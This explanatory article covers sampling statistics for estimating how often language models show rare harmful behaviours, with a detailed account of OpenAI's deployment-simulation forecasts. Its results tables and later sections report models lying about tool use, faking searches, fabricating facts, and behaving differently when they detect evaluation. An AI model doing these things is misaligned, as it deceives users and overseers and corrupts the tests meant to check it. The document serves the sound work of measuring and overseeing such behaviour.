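# Building trustworthy evaluation sets for rare catastrophic model behaviours

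## Why ordinary test sets miss a one-in-ten-thousand behaviour

An evaluation set is a collection of interactions that people use to check how an AI model behaves. Some sets consist of prompts that researchers wrote, and others of records of real conversations with users. Developers of language models use these sets to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. A typical set holds between a few dozen and a few thousand items, which is plenty for a behaviour that appears in one answer out of twenty but far too few for one that appears in one out of ten thousand. A random set of 1,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of containing no example of the rarer behaviour.

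Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of a few thousand examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand queries would occur about 100,000 times in a billion. A clean result on a small sample can therefore create what *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calls "a false sense of security". Tax authorities, payment companies and social network moderators face the same problem with false returns, stolen cards and banned posts, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from survey statistics.

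The *target behaviour* is the rare harmful behaviour whose frequency we want to know. Its *prevalence* is the share of interactions in a defined population that contain it.

### Finding failures, comparing models, estimating a rate

The acceptable ways to choose items for an evaluation set depend on its purpose. A developer who wants to repair a model needs examples of it going wrong, and can use any method to find them. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that search for rare behaviours, defines the task as building a sampler that, for a given model and behaviour, produces probable transcripts showing the behaviour much more often than the model does by itself. Ten such transcripts are useful for repair whether the behaviour occurs once in a thousand interactions or once in a billion, but they don't show how often it occurs.

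Comparing two models requires a fixed set of items and a fixed way of grading them. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when developers call a model "safer than its predecessor", they mean that it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The set can be heavily skewed as long as both models face the same items, and a skewed set is often better for comparison because items that both models pass don't help distinguish them. The result holds for those items, but extending it to ordinary use requires further argument.

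Estimating a rate is harder because the analyst has to know each item's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the sampling procedure picks it for labelling. Without these probabilities, the analyst can't use the share of harmful items in the sample to estimate the share in the population.

### What to fix before the first draw

In our example, a company has a log of 1,000,000 interactions, each consisting of a user's message and the model's answer. One hundred of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, but nobody at the company knows this. The company can pay for 10,000 labels. We assume for now that every label is correct. This is optimistic, because at this prevalence even a small false-alarm rate would mean more false alarms than harmful interactions.

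Estimating a rate starts with defining the population. All interactions with one version of a model in one week are one population, and all the prompts that a team of professional attackers wrote are another, so a rate measured on one does not apply to the other. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks* holds the prompt fixed and estimates the probability that the model's answer is harmful, but cautions that a single such figure is a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment. A log records only one answer per prompt, so the prevalence of a behaviour in the log depends on both what people ask and how the model happened to respond.

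The *sampling frame* is the list or log from which the analyst can draw a sample, and it may be smaller than the population. If some customers switch logging off, their interactions cannot be selected, however large the sample is. The company in the example can learn the prevalence in its log, but anything it asserts about the unlogged customers is an assumption.

The rate of harm also depends on whether you count turns or conversations. Suppose the million interactions are turns in 100,000 conversations of ten turns each. For the same rate per turn, 0.1% of conversations contain harm if each harmful turn is in a different conversation, but only 0.01% do if the harmful turns come ten to a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows a similar gap between users and messages, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of a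 week's active users and 0.01% of messages.

Bunching also makes a sample more likely to miss every harmful turn. If one turn in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 whole conversations of ten turns each will contain no harmful turns 37% of the time when they are scattered, and 90% of the time when they come ten to a conversation. Formulas that treat the 10,000 turns as independent ignore this difference. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that with few items, even the standard correction for clustered questions gave confidence intervals of the wrong width.

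The remaining choice is whether to weight harms by severity. Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation covers how bad the harm would be as well as whether the model makes it more likely. An analyst can account for severity by scoring each harmful interaction and estimating the total score instead of the count, but this makes the estimate less precise. If 99 of the 100 harmful interactions score 1 and the other scores 1,000, the true total is 1,099, and a uniform sample of one interaction in a hundred has a 99% chance of missing the one that scores 1,000. It seems wiser to fix the scale in advance, report the unweighted count next to the weighted total, and sample the most severe categories separately if anyone can tell where to look for them.

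### Ten thousand labels, drawn uniformly

If the company draws 10,000 interactions from the log at random, each with a 1% chance of inclusion, the expected number of harmful cases is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The chance of finding none is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of finding exactly one is also about 37%, of finding two about 18%, and of finding three or more about 8%. Since each case found represents 100 in the log, the company will report a total of 0, 100, 200 or more, depending on luck.

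Statisticians describe such a procedure by imagining that someone repeats it many times. *Bias* is the difference between the average result and the true value. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, and its square root is the *standard error*. Uniform sampling has no bias, because the results 0, 100, 200 and so on average out to 100. An estimator with this property is *unbiased*, which is a statement about the average only. For a share p estimated from n independent draws, the standard error is

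√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.0001,

as large as the rate itself.

How many labels would be enough depends on what the company wants. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, it needs an n for which the chance of seeing none falls to 5%, and solving (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 30,000. One case proves that the behaviour exists and fixes its rate hardly at all. For an estimate within 20% of the truth, McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give a formula that sets 1.96 standard errors equal to the chosen fraction ε of the rate:

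n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (ε² × p).

With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.0001, this comes to about 960,000 draws from an unlimited stream. The company's log is finite, so each label also shrinks the unexamined part, and the figure falls to about 490,000, or half the log. In the unlimited case, n × p is 96 whatever the rate, so an estimate within 20% takes roughly a hundred harmful cases, and the harmless items contribute almost nothing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar estimate for a single prompt, where an event with a probability near one in 100,000 may take on the order of a million sampled answers.

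The margin of error should be set relative to the behaviour's rate, because a margin that looks small in absolute terms can be larger than the rate itself. At a rate of one in ten thousand, a margin of 0.04 percentage points is four times the rate, and the usual formula gives a sample size of only 2,400 draws. McGrath and Burke calculate that a nominal 95% interval from a sample of that size contains the true value 21% of the time. They recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%, and even a 50% margin requires about 150,000 draws at this rate.

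### When no case turns up

More than a third of the time, then, the company will label 10,000 interactions and find no examples of the behaviour. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications that these events could still happen. They recommended a simple formula, now known as the *rule of three*: after n patients without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

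The derivation takes two lines. If the true rate is p, the chance of no case in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%, since any higher rate would make the clean result more surprising still:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The same method works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this generalisation for small early trials.

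If the company samples 10,000 interactions and finds no harmful ones, the result is still compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 300 harmful interactions in the log. With a test set of 1,000, the same result would be compatible with up to 3,000. To support the claim that the rate is below one in ten thousand, the company would need to sample 30,000 interactions and find no harmful ones. It would get that result only 5% of the time, because the true rate is exactly one in ten thousand.

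Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends it over spontaneous reports when a company has to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in its trials, so the assigned frequency can be well above the real one. The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the overstatement compounds when someone combines several such limits. Suppose none of ten kinds of harm appears in the same 10,000 interactions. Adding ten separate limits gives 30 in 10,000, but the sample contains no harm of any kind and so supports a limit of 3 in 10,000 for all ten together. The limits can also mislead when comparing models. Two models with clean records, one on 1,000 items and one on 10,000, get limits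 that differ tenfold purely because of the size of the tests.

### Intervals for tiny counts

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. When the expected count is one, the distribution is far from normal. A common rule of thumb is to use the formula only with at least five expected cases, which requires 50,000 draws at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

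Bowyer and colleagues explain that the recipe estimates the standard error from the sample, so when the sample contains no cases, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the company had proved that harm never happens. With one or two cases, the lower limit falls below zero. In the running example, the interval misses the true rate whenever the count is zero, so a nominal 95% interval captures it only about 63% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data by computer, does not help, because a sample without cases yields only resamples without cases.

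Three replacements are common. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact in that it uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would. Wilson's interval keeps the normal approximation but recomputes the standard error for each candidate rate, and includes every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. A Bayesian *credible interval* starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the data. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible, then after k cases in n draws the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval spans its middle 95%. This interval also has a more direct meaning, because the rate lies inside it with 95% probability,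 given the prior.

For 10,000 uniform draws the 95% intervals are as follows, in harmful interactions per million, where the true value is 100.

| Cases found | Chance of this count | Normal theory | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 369 | 0 to 384 | 3 to 369 |
| 1 | 37% | −96 to 296 | 3 to 557 | 18 to 566 | 24 to 557 |
| 2 | 18% | −77 to 477 | 24 to 722 | 55 to 729 | 62 to 722 |

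When the behaviour never appears in the sample, the upper limit is 369 here, rather than the 300 given by the rule of three, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper limit and the rule of three leaves 5%.

The replacement intervals perform better in simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested interval methods on pass-or-fail evaluations of 15 to 100 items. Wilson's interval contained the true value 95% of the time on average and 91% in its worst setting. The bootstrap and the t-interval, which is closely related to the normal approximation, contained it 83% or 84% of the time on average and 17% at worst.

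Specialists disagree about which replacement is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) reserves Clopper–Pearson for cases where one must be conservative. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) reports that an adjusted version of Clopper–Pearson beats Wilson when the true share is near zero, but may give poor results if the share is wrongly believed to be near zero. Clopper–Pearson looks like the right starting point for a claim that a model is safe enough to release, because setting the upper limit too low is the more serious mistake there. The choice matters less than the disagreement suggests, since the three upper limits in the table nearly agree and none of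 them can make up for having found only one case in 10,000 labels.

The prior needs to be chosen carefully because it can substantially change the estimated limit. After a clean sample of 10,000, the uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 300 per million, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 192 per million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats such conflicts as a reason to use real prior information, and adds that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in a later decision. For the company, last month's measured rate would be an obvious source of prior information, provided the model has not changed since.

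### Weighting by inclusion probability

Better designs give suspicious-looking interactions a higher chance of selection, so that the 10,000 labels include more than one harmful case. This makes the raw share of harmful items in the sample too high. Evaluators correct this with *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each item as one divided by its probability of selection. The survey statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form, now called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, in 1952.

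Let yᵢ be 1 if interaction i is harmful and 0 if it is not, so that the number of harmful interactions in the log is T = Σ yᵢ. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of interaction i, and let Dᵢ be 1 if the sample includes it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

T̂ = Σ Dᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ.

Only Dᵢ varies from one sample to the next, and its average over repeated samples is πᵢ by definition, so the average of T̂ is Σ πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T. Dividing by the size of the log gives the prevalence. By the same argument, replacing yᵢ with a severity score gives the total severity.

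A log of three items illustrates the cancellation. Item A is harmful and looks harmful, and its inclusion probability is 0.8. Item B is harmless, with a probability of 0.5. Item C is harmful but looks harmless, with a probability of 0.2. The sampler decides independently whether to include each item. If included, A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 harmful items and C counts as 1/0.2 = 5. B adds nothing whether or not it is included.

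| Harmful items in the sample | Probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| A only | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| C only | 0.04 | 5 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 2, the true number, although no single sample gives 2. With independent draws, each harmful item adds (1 − π)/π to the variance, which is 0.25 for A and 4 for C. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from C, the harmful item that looked innocent, and this is a constant risk of sampling by suspicion. The interval must also reflect the weights. Clopper–Pearson can't use them because it takes a plain count. According to the particle-physics comparison, Wilson's interval extends to weighted samples once the analyst substitutes the right variance.

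### Why a set of hard cases gives no rate

The proof holds only if every πᵢ is known and is above zero for every harmful item. Test sets of difficult cases usually meet neither condition. Suppose someone at the company searches the log for alarming words, collects 1,000 of the matches, and finds 40 harmful interactions among them. The raw share is 4%, or 400 times the prevalence in the log. If the 1,000 were chosen at random from 2,500 matches, each case counts for 2.5 and the estimated number of harmful matches is 100. If they were chosen at random from 25,000 matches, each counts for 25 and the estimate is 1,000. The same labelled items could produce either estimate. If the person chose whatever looked worst, there are no known probabilities to divide by. Harmful interactions without alarming words had no chance of selection under any of these procedures, so weighting cannot account for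 them. The company learns only one thing about frequency, which is that its log contains at least 40 harmful interactions.

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI explains that it built its Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, because the older tests had become too easy to show progress. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The proportional improvement from one model to the next may not carry over to real traffic either. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of compliant answers from 27% to 92%, which cut failures by 89%, but OpenAI estimated a cut of 65% for challenging mental-health conversations in real traffic.

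## Uniform sampling of real traffic: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Uniform sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a rate, but a new model has no public traffic to sample before its release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a workaround called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of harmful replies as a forecast and compared it with the newer model's behaviour in real use.

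The design needs many labels. OpenAI's largest sample had 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand replies should appear about 70 times in a sample of that size, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 23%. OpenAI could label far more replies than the company in our example because it used a language model as the labeller.

### From old conversations to a forecast

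The procedure has five steps. First, the analysts draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, Y. For each one, they keep the conversation through that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest. Conversations with more turns are more likely to be sampled, so the resulting rates are per reply, not per conversation.

Second, the candidate model, X, writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the live product and its tools. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for this combination of new model and old traffic, and r(X → Y) for the share of replies that show a given behaviour. They want to estimate r(X), the share once X is in use. Because X writes only one reply per prefix, the simulation leaves out how a user and a new model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did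 not noticeably improve the estimates.

Third, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking. Fourth, the team adds any important new kinds to its list and freezes a grading procedure for each one. In this study, GPT-5 Thinking followed written instructions to grade only the last reply in each conversation. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Fifth, after the release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations. The team then checks whether it missed any kind of failure, whether it predicted the direction of each change, and how close the forecast rates were.

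If the graders changed between the forecast and the check, nobody could tell a change in the model from a change in the grading. But graders that stay the same can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate.

Uniform sampling therefore makes the flagged share an unbiased estimate of r(X → Y), as the grader measures it. Whether r(X → Y) is close to r(X) depends on how well the simulation matches real use, and a larger sample does not improve that match.

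Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The sampling frame was much narrower than OpenAI's whole traffic. It covered ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic and the coding agent Codex. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. People with harmful intentions might well prefer temporary chats, and these rates can't show whether they do.

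### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

In the main study, OpenAI used GPT-5.2's traffic to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The table gives the rates of seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns show the factor by which the forecast missed the measured rate, and the factor by which an assumption of no change from GPT-5.2 would have missed it.

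| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
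| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 launches. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, and any method that puts them in roughly the right order will get a high correlation.

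Some of the misses are small enough to be due to chance. If the forecasts used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the self-harm forecast would be based on about 11 cases, with a standard error of about 3.3 cases, or 30%. The calculator-hacking forecast would be based on only about three cases, but the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for three cases in 200,000 is 4.4 per 100,000. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000, so chance does not explain that miss.

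### Against hard prompts and against no change

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused failures in the past. Results on this set don't directly give the failure rate in real traffic, so for each kind of disallowed content, they used the three earlier models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the failure rate on these prompts and the logarithm of the real rate. They then used the line to estimate the real rate for GPT-5.4. The other method assumed that the previous model's rate would continue.

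The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Nine kinds of disallowed content over three launches give 27 changes to predict, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these 13. The hard prompts got seven right, all of which the simulation also got right. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the set could not indicate a direction. Without those three, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, which is about what chance would give. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

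The hard prompts can mislead about rates, as they did for non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes that involve no direct violence). GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the hard prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 on none, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Its actual rate in ordinary use was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.3. The simulation had forecast 12.0.

To compare rate forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by how improbable it made the count that later turned up. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, the loss is

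−[ K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p) ] / N,

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the hard prompts in six of nine categories. To test the average difference, they flipped the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations. An average at least this favourable to the simulation came up in 24 of them, a p-value of 0.047.

The assumption of no change was harder to beat. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and that their simulation has a fixed bias which matters most when little has changed. Measured by the factor of error, the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This is somewhat reassuring,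 since developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change a lot.

This loss gives most of the weight to common behaviours. Without the fabricated-facts category, the total would have favoured the simulation. The forecast for extremism was wrong by a factor of 3.5 but barely affected the total. A comparison scored this way therefore gives little evidence of how well either method forecasts the rarest behaviours.

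### Corrections to the preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study, which means they filed their predictions and analysis plan before seeing the results, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit. They first filed on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed new forecasts. The table shows these April forecasts. Although they date from after the release, the team could not have fitted them to the outcomes, because no member looked at the outcomes until April 21.

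After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in what it had filed. A coding error had made the estimates from the hard prompts worse. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison, and the team corrected them.

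The p-value against the assumption of no change was 0.64 with the March forecasts, 0.20 with the April ones and 0.66 after the corrections. Against the hard prompts, it was 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047. Williams and colleagues state that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts existed before the release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The results for the earlier launches are retrospective. The evidence suggests that the simulation is good at predicting the direction of large changes, but that its advantage in predicting rates is still unproven.

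### The replay environment and changing traffic

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. After the release the two causes can be separated, by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ].

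Only the traffic differs in the first bracket. In the second, the model and the traffic are the same, so any gap comes from the replay environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, they partly cancel, and a forecast can be accurate by accident.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. That is plausible and encouraging, but forecasts for later models are needed to test it.

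The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task and read and change files as they go. The developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

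OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section of forecasts made by simulating internal Codex traffic, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

Changes in traffic mattered less than the environment in this study, but they were not negligible. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. Some of that weekly variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made during the period, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from the whole period of the older model's use, and now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

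Recent traffic is no help when a new model can do things the old one could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. People had used the earlier models for shorter work, so a log of their conversations would contain few cases of a model working on its own for a long time. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which all come from one series of fairly similar models, are not evidence about such jumps in capability.

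### Evaluation awareness

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and this *evaluation awareness* is another source of bias. If a model behaves differently in a test, the measured rate will be wrong for ordinary use, however large the test is. Prefixes from real conversations should reduce the problem because they resemble ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including coding tasks and mathematics questions, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The copy usually recognised these evaluations by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer under a particular filename. The real conversations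 it misclassified were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The second measure was how often the model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, which it did in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of the samples in two groups of conventional alignment tests. The third was how often it reasoned about oversight of any kind, which Williams and colleagues call metagaming. It did this in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own traffic in this experiment. A new model may more often reason that it is being tested, because it would be continuing conversations in an older model's style.

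In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, although a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better than usual. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. The bias can therefore go in either direction, depending on what the model takes the test to be about, so an analyst can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

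### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

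An average error of a factor of 2.44 is respectable for conversations two or three years old, but the errors varied widely. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The raw errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. WildChat contains little work of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

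Outside auditors are also at a disadvantage because developers don't usually publish a model's full reasoning, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to recognise without it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

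Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and ranking them by those scores gave nearly the same order as ranking them by flagged WildChat replies. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat results might reflect a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary failures. The second explanation seems more likely given the sample size. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand replies would appear about once in 10,000 prompts, so common failures must have produced nearly all of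 the WildChat ranking.

### How rare a failure can be and still turn up

The forecasts cover only behaviours that someone has already thought to track. Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out any unknown kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4 that occurred above a certain rate, and they calculated in advance what that rate would be for a sample of real conversations.

They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with an expected count of exactly ten is not common enough, because its actual count would fall below ten about 46% of the time. They also allowed for up to ten different new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Giving each kind an equal part of that 5% leaves 0.5% apiece. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

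P(fewer than 10 cases in N replies) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

For a rare behaviour, this holds when the expected count N × θ is about 20. If N is about 700,000, θ is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 in 100,000.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, which supports the claim that none occurred more often than that threshold. The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is that, in retrospect, the audit would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release, and calculator hacking was relatively common. If the audit detected only half the cases of a subtler behaviour, and needed ten detected cases to flag it, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000.

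The threshold also depends on the sample size. For 200,000 replies, roughly the number of conversations from each of the earlier models, the same calculation gives 20 / 200,000, or one in ten thousand. The behaviour in our running example would be just common enough for the audit to catch reliably.

OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a behaviour lower, at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, no more than the company in our example expects from its 10,000 labels. The figure is therefore better read as the rate below which the method is no use than as a rate it can measure. WildChat's limit is similar. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000.

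Many catastrophic failures would be rarer still. Williams and colleagues give the example of one that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely, and estimating its rate to within 20% would take about a billion. They suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling, drawing more heavily on conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias. Stratified sampling would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability of the model and that no conversation in the old traffic would provoke.

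## Stratified sampling: measuring what comment moderation misses

Stratified sampling divides the population into bands and draws a fixed number of items at random from each. It works best when a classifier can gather most of the rare cases into a small band, which the analyst can sample more heavily. The method suits content moderation because platforms that delete banned comments usually have a classifier that scores comments, and they need to know how many banned comments are still up.

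The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that each platform could choose the test data and metric that make it look best. They propose that platforms report precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed comments that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking comments that the platform removed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since imposed common templates for these reports, which platforms have had to use since July 2025.

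### Precision is cheap and recall is expensive

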